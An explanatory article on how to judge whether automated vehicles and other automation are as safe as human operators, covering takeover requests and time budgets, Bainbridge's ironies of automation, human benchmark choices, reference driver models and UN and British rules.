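# Judging whether automation is as safe as the human operator it replaces

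## What remains for people to do when their work is automated

Automation seldom takes over all of a person's work. When a machine does what a driver, pilot, train driver, ship's officer or clinician used to do, a person often stays on to watch it, take control when it cannot continue, or help it from a distance. Whether the new arrangement is as safe as the old one therefore depends on the quality of the machine, how well the person does the remaining work, and the handover, which is the transfer of control or responsibility between an automated system and a person, in either direction.

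### A lane closure on the motorway

A car is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h. An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes while the person behind the wheel reads an article on the central display. The British Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* that such a system performs the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads. It does so only within its operating limits, which are the conditions (place, weather, speed and the like) its makers designed it for. This system cannot handle roadworks, and cones close the lane about 330 metres ahead, 12 seconds away at the car's present speed.

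The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for those 12 seconds. It classes road construction as an unplanned event, and as soon as the car detects one, it must issue a takeover request, the signal that a person should take control. At second zero, a warning appears and the article disappears, because the car must suspend any non-driving activity on its own displays. This rule doesn't cover a printed book in the driver's hands. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it may not stop yet unless the situation requires it.

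The takeover is the person's part of the handover, in which the driver notices, understands, decides and acts. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) describes processes that run in parallel. The driver returns their hands and feet to the controls, looks back at the road and begins to scan it, and works out what is wrong and what to do about it. Any of these can be the slowest. For example, a driver who is eating may decide on a manoeuvre before finding somewhere to put the food.

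The car must escalate its warning by the fourth second. At about that moment the driver, now holding the wheel, steers towards the open lane, which switches the system off and ends the takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect as a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. Four seconds is a plausible value. In one experiment covered by the review, drivers who had been reading averaged 3.6 seconds if they were young and 4.3 if they were old.

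A short takeover time does not prove that the takeover was safe. The time budget, which runs from the takeover request to the point at which the system can no longer cope, was 12 seconds, so a driver who takes over after 4 seconds has 8 left to find a gap and move into it. The first turn of the wheel may be wrong, and drivers keep correcting what they do as they see its effect.

If the driver instead does nothing, the car may begin what the Regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre ten seconds after the request, and normally no earlier. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 100 km/h, that takes about 7 seconds and 96 metres. A car that held its speed for the full ten seconds would need about 375 metres from request to standstill, but the cones are 330 metres away. To stop before them, it has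 to slow down during the wait or brake hard at the end. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unplanned event, the Regulation requires only that the car issue the request on detection.

In this second version, the fallback (whoever or whatever must make the operation safe when the automation cannot continue) was first the driver and then the car. The car had to reach a safe state, a condition it can hold without immediate danger. How safe that state is depends on the vehicle. If it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, it may reach the hard shoulder, but otherwise it will stop in its own lane with traffic coming up behind.

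In the third and worst version, a silent failure, the car misreads the lane markings, does not detect its error, and carries on towards the cones without warning. McDonald and colleagues point out that the system can issue a request only if it detects that it needs help, and limits in its sensors may prevent it from doing so.

### Who is the fallback

The driver in this example was on call, free to read but obliged to answer. In other arrangements, the person has more or less to do. The usual scale for road vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (automation everywhere). Railways use a separate scale, with grades of automation from 0 to 4. Levels 2 to 4 and grades 2 to 4 matter most here, and they correspond roughly to the four arrangements as follows.

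| Arrangement | What the person does | Fallback | Road | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Watches throughout and steps in unprompted | The supervisor, at once | Level 2 | Grade 2: the train runs itself between stations with a driver in the cab |
| On call | Does other things, but answers requests | The person, within the time budget | Level 3 | Grade 3, loosely: no driver in the cab, but an attendant on board |
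| Help from a distance | Advises, gives permission or, in some schemes, drives | Usually the system | Level 4 with remote staff | Grade 4 with a control room |
| No person available | Nothing | The system, which must reach a safe state | Level 4 | Grade 4: no staff needed on board |

At level 2, the automation steers and controls speed, while the human is a supervisor who watches the system and is expected to step in when it errs. UN Regulation No. 171 places driver control assistance systems at level 2. The supervisor is not guaranteed a warning and must find every error the system fails to detect.

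At level 3, the machine takes over the monitoring and the person becomes the fallback. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this person as a user capable of intervening "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving related activities". The permitted activity and the permitted delay therefore depend on each other, since a driver who may sleep needs more time than one who may only read, but the definition doesn't specify how long either should have. McDonald and colleagues write in their summary of level 3 that takeover requests guide the transfer of control "except during automation failures", so a person who is allowed to look away is also the fallback for failures that come without a takeover request.

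Remote assistance and remote driving are easy to confuse. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or permission, for example to cross a solid line around a broken-down lorry, and the vehicle keeps control of its own movement. A drafting proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes remote intervention as support with a tactical decision for a system that continues to perform the entire driving task. In remote driving, the distant person controls the vehicle's movement directly. If the data link fails, a remotely assisted vehicle can wait, but a remotely driven one must reach a safe state without its driver.

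At level 4, the system does not rely on a person to take over as long as it stays within its operating limits. The safety argument therefore depends entirely on the system reaching a safe state by itself. A train on a protected track can usually brake and wait, a car can do so with more risk, and an aircraft in flight cannot do so at all.

The levels and grades record who is responsible for what by design, not how safe a system is or what people actually do. A level 2 driver who reads is behaving like a level 3 user, but in a car that will not reliably alert them when they need to take over. Roles also change within a single journey. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*, a comparison of official terms, notes that the SAE standard treats driver, passenger and fallback-ready user as mutually exclusive at any one time, so the person reading on the motorway changed roles in the few seconds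 of the takeover.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation does to the people who remain. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room keep temperatures, flows and pressures within bounds. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the rare and difficult ones, and nobody selected them to suit people's strengths.

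An operator needs practised control skills to take over from automation. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may be a novice again when they have to take over. Conditions are then likely to be abnormal and to require more skill than usual.

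The operator also needs to understand the plant. Operators learn this by acting and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no way to acquire. Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form one, while the driver in the example had about four seconds.

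Watching is no easier, because even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge's more serious objection is that even a supervisor who never tired couldn't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, since the computer is used because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Good automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who stand by.

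Bainbridge's argument is supported by a modest number of experiments and by experience in plants, but it does not measure how much automation improves or reduces safety, and some of the findings she cites count against it. In work by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but overall performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with the autopilot. Bainbridge also did not think that every system needs a person to step in when it fails. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and she thought the process should not be built if engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The ironies apply most strongly between these cases, where shutting down is hard or expensive and a person has just enough time to intervene.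 In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) considered the ironies relevant enough to look for them again in case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology.

### What an evaluation has to judge

If Bainbridge is right, testing the machine and the person separately will not do. The reason shows up in a simple sum. Harm per kilometre is roughly

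M + (R × f) + (S × m)

where M is the rate of crashes that no intervention could have prevented, R the rate of takeover requests, f the share of requests that end in harm, S the rate of silent failures, and m the share of those that the person misses, with harm as the result. (The sum leaves out the harm people do by stepping in when they need not.) Engineers can lower R and S by improving the machine. But f and m belong to the person, and they may rise as R and S fall, because the person gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention.

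In a hypothetical example, a car asks its driver to take over once every 10,000 km, and one takeover in 1,000 ends in harm, which gives one harmful takeover per 10 million km. A better version makes half as many requests, but its drivers are out of practice and one takeover in 400 now ends in harm, which gives one per 8 million km. The car and driver together are less safe even though the automation has improved. A larger improvement in the automation would have outweighed the drivers' loss of skill, so only measurement can show whether a new version is safer overall.

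In *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, said that automation would probably reduce road casualties but that the claim of a reduction of more than 90% was untested. It expected that some ordinary, careful drivers might crash more often where they had to take over in an emergency. It advised avoiding handovers from machine to human unless developers could show that a badly managed one would not kill or seriously injure anyone, and it acknowledged that it lacked statistically valid data on whether better design could meet that condition.

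In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the rules require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. This standard is a human benchmark, meaning the measured or modelled safety of human operators with which the automated arrangement is compared. Evidence about the benchmark shows how safe the work was before automation. The result depends on which humans are chosen, since a competent driver is not the same as the average one.

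Researchers use simulators to study what people do in dangerous events that are too rare to wait for and too risky to stage on the road. They can present the same lane closure to a hundred drivers and vary how much time the drivers have to respond. They need separate evidence to establish whether those drivers would behave the same way in real traffic.

The intervention rate is the number of times people step in per hour, mile or case during real work. The International Transport Forum considered interventions relevant because the vehicle might have crashed if nobody had acted, and it wanted the counts to be accompanied by information about each system's capabilities. Without that information, a low rate could mean that the machine was capable, the route was easy or the supervisor was not looking.

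Only field data can show how often the whole arrangement leads to harm. Such data require exposure, meaning the amount of work over which events are counted, and rare harms require a great deal of it. McDonald and colleagues expect that real-world testing alone will hardly ever give conclusive proof for a system still under development. The new UN rules therefore call for simulation, track tests and road trials together, and for monitoring after deployment. A Japanese delegate explained, in the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, than on strict tests with a pass mark. Monitoring also has to continue because, as the International Transport Forum had already noted, a software upgrade can radically change how a vehicle performs, so that data from before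 the upgrade no longer describe its performance.

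## Choosing the human benchmark

Whether a machine is "as safe as the operator" depends on who the operator is, where they work, which harms count and how the amount of work is measured. These choices can decide the answer before anyone collects data on the machine.

### Which human, in which conditions

In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, the British government points out that the average across human drivers includes people who are drunk or distracted, and people who can drive well but don't always take care. A careful and competent driver is therefore a higher standard than the average driver. The Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, had earlier consulted the public on both standards and on a third, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. All respondents agreed that self-driving vehicles should be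 safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

The people a machine replaces may differ from the general population. Airlines and railways select, train and medically examine their operators, so the general population would be far too low a standard for automation that replaces them. When a robotaxi takes passengers from professional taxi drivers, its effect on road safety is the difference between its record and theirs. If it mostly carries people who would otherwise have driven home drunk, it can make roads much safer even with a mediocre record.

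The benchmark's driving conditions matter as much as its drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists the road, the weather, the light, the vehicle and the ages of driver and victim among the factors a fair comparison has to match. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

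An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a comparison. Human drivers cover 100 million km a year on easy roads and the same distance on hard ones. A new system works only on the easy roads, so it takes over all the driving there.

| | Distance (million km) | Crashes | Crashes per 10 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, easy roads | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Humans, hard roads | 100 | 100 | 10 |
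| Humans, all roads | 200 | 120 | 6 |
| System, easy roads | 100 | 30 | 3 |

On the roads where the system operates, it crashes 50% more often than the people it replaced, and the yearly total rises from 120 crashes to 130. The maker can still truthfully advertise that the system has half the crash rate of the average driver.

Even when the system and the human drivers are compared on the same roads, the result depends on which humans are chosen. Suppose that human drivers have 20 crashes in 100 million easy kilometres, or 2 per 10 million, and that drunk drivers account for 5 of those crashes and 5 million of those kilometres. The sober drivers then have 15 crashes in 95 million km, or about 1.6 per 10 million. An improved system with a rate of 1.8 would be safer than the average driver on those roads but less safe than the average sober driver. It would reduce crashes overall, but a sober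 driver who switched to it would be slightly worse off.

A vehicle's safety features can also make its automation look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same new car by hand would do even better. They call this a risk subsidy, and they cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment, even though the cars did much better than the American fleet as a whole.

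### Which harms, and per unit of what

Deaths matter most but are rare. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one per 74 million miles. Minor crashes are more common, so comparing them takes less driving, but a system may have fewer of them than human drivers and still do badly in severe crashes.

Counting only the crashes where the machine is at fault can also hide risky driving. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver, with the other driver at fault every time. Koopman and Widen therefore want a system to do better than human drivers both on crashes where it is at fault and on all crashes. The total also reflects how well the system avoids crashes when other people make mistakes.

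The unit of exposure should reflect what creates the risk. For a car journey, distance is usually the sensible choice, because the destination is equally far whoever drives. If a system drives at 60 km/h where people drive at 90 and has the same number of crashes per kilometre, it has a third fewer per hour, but the passenger's risk on the journey is the same. Much of the danger in a flight comes at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight is often more informative than one per kilometre. Robotaxis drive some distance empty, with nobody on board to be hurt, which complicates the comparison.

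A lower total can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but the additional deaths are among people who never chose to ride in it. They also discuss a European Commission ethics report that would allow no category of road user to face more harm. The British draft principles rule out only a "disproportionate" increase for any group.

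### Building a benchmark from records

The usual way to match conditions is to divide human driving into cells, such as motorways by day or city streets at night, and calculate a crash rate for each. The benchmark is then the average of those rates, weighted by where the automated system drives:

B = Σ (wᵢ × hᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of the system's distance in cell i, and hᵢ is the human crash rate in that cell. If the system in the example drove 80% of its distance on easy roads and 20% on hard ones, its benchmark would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 crashes per 10 million km, below the all-roads figure of 6.

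Dividing the human crash data into finer cells makes the comparison fairer but noisier. A street that had four human crashes last year could easily have two or six this year by chance. The analyst also needs to know how far people drove in each cell, and traffic counts seldom cover every street at every hour. According to the British government, some police forces have had problems collecting crash data, which hardly affect national trends but make local comparisons less reliable. A system that operates in only one city has to be judged by local comparisons.

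People also leave many crashes unreported. Two drivers may settle a scrape between themselves, whereas an automated vehicle records every contact and its operator may have to report it. Suppose the police know of 300 crashes, and a survey of drivers suggests that a quarter of all crashes go unreported, which makes the corrected total 300 ÷ 0.75 = 400. A fleet with 350 crashes over the same distance looks worse than human drivers before the correction and better after it. If the unreported share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the human total lies between 333 and 500, and the fleet's total could be higher or lower. Analysts can avoid much of this uncertainty by counting only harms that are hard to hide, such as deaths or crashes that set off an airbag, but these are less frequent.

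Records are least helpful when the benchmark is a careful driver. The British draft principles call for data representing unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers. Police may note that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many kilometres sober, attentive people drove without crashing.

### Building a benchmark from a model

A computer model of an attentive driver avoids this gap. Testers put the model and the automated system into the same simulated situation and see which of them crashes. UN Regulation No. 157, which governs the lane keeping system in the motorway example, contains two such models. It has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the models work in the three situations they cover: another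 car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the system should avoid it too. If the model crashes, the system only has to limit the damage.

One of the models, called the competent and careful driver, uses fixed thresholds. The modelled driver treats the movement of a car in the next lane as ordinary wandering as long as the car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane. When the car goes further, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The driver then brakes if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under 2 seconds, and the braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared.

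These values determine which crashes the regulator excuses. If a car at a steady 70 km/h moves in front of a system travelling at 100 km/h, the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. It shrinks by 9.6 metres during the reference driver's reaction time and by about 7 more before the speeds match, so the reference driver crashes if the gap is less than about 16.5 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone. If the reference driver reacted half a second slower, the limit would be nearly 21 metres, and the regulator would excuse more of the system's crashes. Olleja and colleagues note that the Regulation gives no sources for the values, although a document from the Japanese car industry explains some of the choices.

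The other reference driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can anticipate danger. Its developers argued in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) that models which either do nothing or brake fully leave out defensive driving, in which a good driver slows gently before there is an emergency. Fuzzy logic lets the model grade danger on a scale from none to full instead of waiting for a threshold. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared when a situation looks risky and at up to 6 when a crash is imminent. They found that anticipation reduced the number of situations that counted as unpreventable, so including the model would raise the standard. They also judged it the most suitable of the four models they compared using real traffic data, but they were assessing their own model.

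Olleja and colleagues tested both reference driver models on 38 near-crashes recorded in the cars of American volunteers. In each, another car cut in and the real driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. The threshold model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier than the real drivers, perhaps because it reacts too readily to small sideways movements.

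A sample of near-crashes favours the humans, since by definition they avoided a collision. That probably doesn't fully explain the three crashes, because only 3 of the 685 events the researchers sampled from had ended in a crash. The researchers also excluded distracted drivers and drivers who steered instead of braking, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with people in general. It does show that one regulation describes two quite different drivers as competent and careful. Using a lenient reference driver excuses crashes that attentive people avoid, while using an overcautious one may encourage manufacturers to build cars that brake unexpectedly in front of other drivers.

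Waymo, an American robotaxi company, has its own reference driver, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Unlike the UN's threshold model, NIEON has no fixed reaction time. Its reaction time starts when another road user first does something an attentive driver would not expect. It responds quickly to a sudden surprise, such as a car swerving, and more slowly when the evidence builds gradually, as when a car ahead drifts. This is closer to how people behave, but the result depends on a judgement about what a driver would expect. Nobody always watches the conflict, so a system that matches NIEON should do better than most people in the same situation. The British government mentions an operator that compares its system with an "ideal human driver", and thinks such a driver may, under some definitions, resemble a careful and competent one.

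A reference driver model that only responds to a conflict cannot show whether a good driver would have got into it. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, observe that people usually avoid stopping on a blind bend, even though the driver behind has a duty not to hit them. They also object that the regulator has to write a driving algorithm and prove that it is sound, and that a system that must equal the reference in every scenario may end up as a copy of it. They would instead forbid some outcomes, such as causing a collision when everyone else behaves reasonably, and set maximum rates for the rest. This approach needs no human benchmark, but the regulator still has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

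### The legal tests in late 2026

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the safety principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with the vehicles than without them. The government published its draft principles in June 2026, and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September as the closing date for comments.

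The draft has no numerical target. The government argues that early fleets will be too small to show that one has been met, and that crash statistics only become available after a vehicle is authorised. It proposes to judge behaviour instead, such as how well the vehicle anticipates hazards and obeys traffic rules. It assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, taken together, be as safe as those drivers, but a machine can drive faultlessly in a test and still fail in some way that no human would. The principles also leave out the moment when the vehicle returns control to a person, which other parts of the British framework are to cover, so a vehicle could meet this standard even if it and its driver together did not.

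The new UN regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally numbered 185, sets much the same standard as Britain's but is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and will treat it as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A parallel instrument, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect through national law. In Canada, for example, it becomes enforceable only once the government writes it into domestic regulation, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

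The UN standard leaves the choice of human benchmark largely to the manufacturer. A proposal for official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they interpret it, using a reference driver, a set of behaviours or both, and the guidance would not favour any approach. Governments may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the rule could apply before there is agreed guidance on how to interpret it. Interpretations already differ. According to the British consultation, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard based on someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, which is well above what most people would mean by competent.

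Railways compare whole systems, including signals, procedures and the driver, instead of the driver alone. Under a principle that French engineers call *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), a new rail system must carry no more overall risk than a comparable existing one. One hazard may therefore increase if another falls by enough, so risk could move from passengers to track workers or the other way round.

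Under aviation's "equivalent level of safety", the authority can approve an aircraft design that does not meet an airworthiness requirement to the letter if other features compensate for the difference. The benchmark is the protection the rule was meant to give, so there is no need to define a model pilot. Researchers for the European regulator applied the same idea to operations when they asked whether one pilot could safely manage the cruise alone. In that case, it is hard to establish how much safety the second pilot had been providing.

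### Whether parity is enough

If a system is already slightly safer than the people it would replace, waiting for a better one means more people die. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year on the roads where a system can work, and the system would cause 900. Each year of delay then leads to 100 additional deaths, or fewer if the system would have spread slowly. Koopman and Widen trace the popular version of this argument to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which used a 10% improvement as its example. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 post, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who makes the case by analogy with medicine, where doctors end a trial early if a treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong. More than 39,000 Americans had died on the roads the previous year.

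Schneier contrasts this with the view of a writer with a forthcoming book on automated driving, who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths and injuries as the road trials have had. This argument is weak as it stands, because drug researchers compare patients on the drug with patients who are not on it, and some deaths may be expected in both groups. The analogy works better on consent, because pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

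A stronger reason to demand more than parity is that nobody can measure parity precisely when the decision is made. If the human benchmark is one death per 74 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 220 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A benchmark that ignores road type can be several times too high or too low, an error much larger than a 10% advantage. Koopman and Widen add that every car in a fleet has the same software, so one bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that nobody would expect from the fleet's earlier record. A wide safety margin protects against such errors, although it may also keep a useful system off the road.

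Public opinion also seems to favour a safety margin. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which people found a system tolerable if it was four to five times as safe as a human driver, and broadly acceptable only if it was about a hundred times as safe. These are stated preferences, and people may become more or less lenient once they have ridden in automated vehicles.

The British government decided against a standard above careful and competent driving, arguing that nobody had defined one that could be measured and that it would delay the benefits. Careful and competent drivers are already safer than average, so the decision is less of a concession to industry than it sounds. Participants in the government's workshops were more willing to accept the standard once they understood that it was stricter than matching the average driver. The case against delay is strong when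 a system has met that standard on the roads it will use, but much weaker when the evidence is a comparison with the national average.

The International Transport Forum suggested starting instead from Vision Zero, the policy Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, under which nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Under this policy, matching a human driver may justify letting a system start operating, but its maker would still have to prevent further deaths where it could.

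## How long people take to resume control

The driver in the motorway example turned the wheel about four seconds after the takeover request. Researchers have timed this response in well over a hundred experiments, with averages from under one second to almost twenty. Some of the variation comes from when researchers stop timing, and much of the rest depends on how much time the driver had to take over.

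### Where the clock stops

A takeover starts when the driver perceives the request. The driver then looks up, frees their hands, understands the situation, decides what to do, acts, and returns the car to steady driving. Researchers can't directly observe understanding or deciding, so they time the visible events around these stages. The table shows invented times for an imaginary driver who was holding a phone. Most of the names come from the list in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019).

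| Event | Seconds after the request | Name of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the phone | 0.5 | Gaze response time |
| Eyes reach the road | 0.9 | Eyes-on-road time |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.7 | Hands-on-wheel time |
| Wheel turns by more than 2 degrees | 2.9 | Takeover time |
| Car starts to change lane | 4.6 | Lane change response time |
| Car runs steadily in the new lane | 9.5 | Time to stabilise |

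Researchers could report the same takeover time as 1.7 or 2.9 seconds, depending on how they define its end. The international standard ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving", which Liang and colleagues found researchers interpret in two ways. Some use the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel or a press of a button. Others use the first deliberate steering or braking. Liang and colleagues chose deliberate input, partly because earlier experiments had found that the time to get physically ready hardly changes between scenarios. Measuring only until the driver's hands reach the wheel may therefore miss most of what makes one takeover harder than another.

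Researchers who agree that deliberate input marks the return of control still set different thresholds for it. Some use a sudden acceleration of the steering wheel instead of the usual steering angle, and some report only that the driver "gave an input". If the threshold is very low, the jolt of a hand landing on the wheel can register as a decision to steer.

When to start timing can be just as unclear. In one experiment the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request to take over, so a driver who reacted early might have been responding to the obstacle rather than the request. Zhang and colleagues left out 16 reports because drivers had received several cues at different times.

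### What 129 studies found

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, while the largest earlier review covered 25. It includes 520 mean takeover times from 4,556 participants, each for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. These means average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment near the low end, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. The longest mean came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and took control when it suited them.

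The figure of 2.72 seconds is an average over different tasks, warnings, levels of urgency and end points, which included steering, braking and button presses. It is not a human constant, though it is often quoted as one. The comparisons within experiments are more informative because in each one the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same, so the difference is probably an effect of that change.

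| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time | Studies compared |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 s | Four or five |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | Four or five |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Four or five |
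| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Four or five |

Drivers take far longer to resume control when they are holding a phone than when they are watching a film on a mounted screen. Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing the takeover request and working out what it meant. They concluded that drivers should not use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible. The UN rule that suspends activities on the car's own displays doesn't cover phones.

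Age had no consistent effect on how long people took to resume control. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but they may drive more cautiously and take control promptly even when there is no need to hurry.

The averages are probably too short for ordinary driving, partly because many participants had practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and a single earlier takeover made them a second faster. A driver who has to take over twice a year is more like a participant in the first trial than one in the fifth. Researchers also usually leave out drivers who never react. If 19 of 20 drivers take over after an average of 3 seconds and the twentieth does nothing, the published mean is 3 seconds, which excludes the most dangerous result. Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, where drivers may feel less at risk than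 on the road.

### Why people take longer than they need

Drivers tend to take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed earlier work and ran their own experiment. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, they found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, respectively. The longer takeover times are unlikely to mean that the drivers with 7 seconds were less able than those with 3.

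Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern using a distinction from Summala's review of braking in ordinary cars, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors, sit up and adjust the seat before taking the wheel, so the extra time they take is mostly a matter of choice. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between studies, gives a mean of 2.15 seconds for a typical urgent takeover and 3.43 seconds for the same takeover without urgency.

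In their own experiment, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to hand over and resume control without time pressure, while either watching the system or reading a newspaper. The drivers took substantially longer to resume control than drivers did in the urgent scenarios that most earlier studies tested, and their times were slower and more varied when they were reading. Planned motorway exits are similarly unhurried, and in normal use they should be much more common than emergencies.

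The mean takeover time in a study can be shorter or longer than the time drivers need. Drivers who average 2 seconds in an emergency may be swerving or braking blindly, and those who average 10 seconds in a relaxed handover may need less. To find out how much time drivers need, an experimenter has to shorten the time available until the takeovers start to go wrong.

### How much time to allow

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how long a time budget should be. They write it as a sum:

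time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left to finish the manoeuvre after the driver's first deliberate input, which is when most researchers stop timing. It was calculated for ten experiments by subtracting the takeover time from the time budget that the experimenters had recommended. The mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6.00 seconds, so the buffer made up more than two thirds of the recommended budget.

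The 6-second average is a rough guide at best. The buffers in the ten experiments range from about 4 seconds to about 12, and excluding the longest lowers the mean to 5.3. In eight of the ten, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one. Several experiments compared only two budgets, such as 4 and 7 seconds, so they could not rule out that 9 would have been better. The average buffer therefore partly reflects which budgets researchers happened to test.

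In a more direct test, described by Liang and colleagues, Li and colleagues compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit. That result depends on the limit and the scenario. Speed also matters. Another study concluded that a 7-second budget was suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

If the time budget is much too short, drivers overreact or crash. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. There is less evidence for the decline than for the improvement. A very early request may look like a false alarm, which is dangerous if the driver ignores it, and a long handover wastes time the driver could have spent on something else. However, they count comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome and expect safety itself to level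 off. In one study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. This pattern of improvement and decline is a hypothesis drawn from separate experiments, and Liang and colleagues describe the simulator work needed to measure it.

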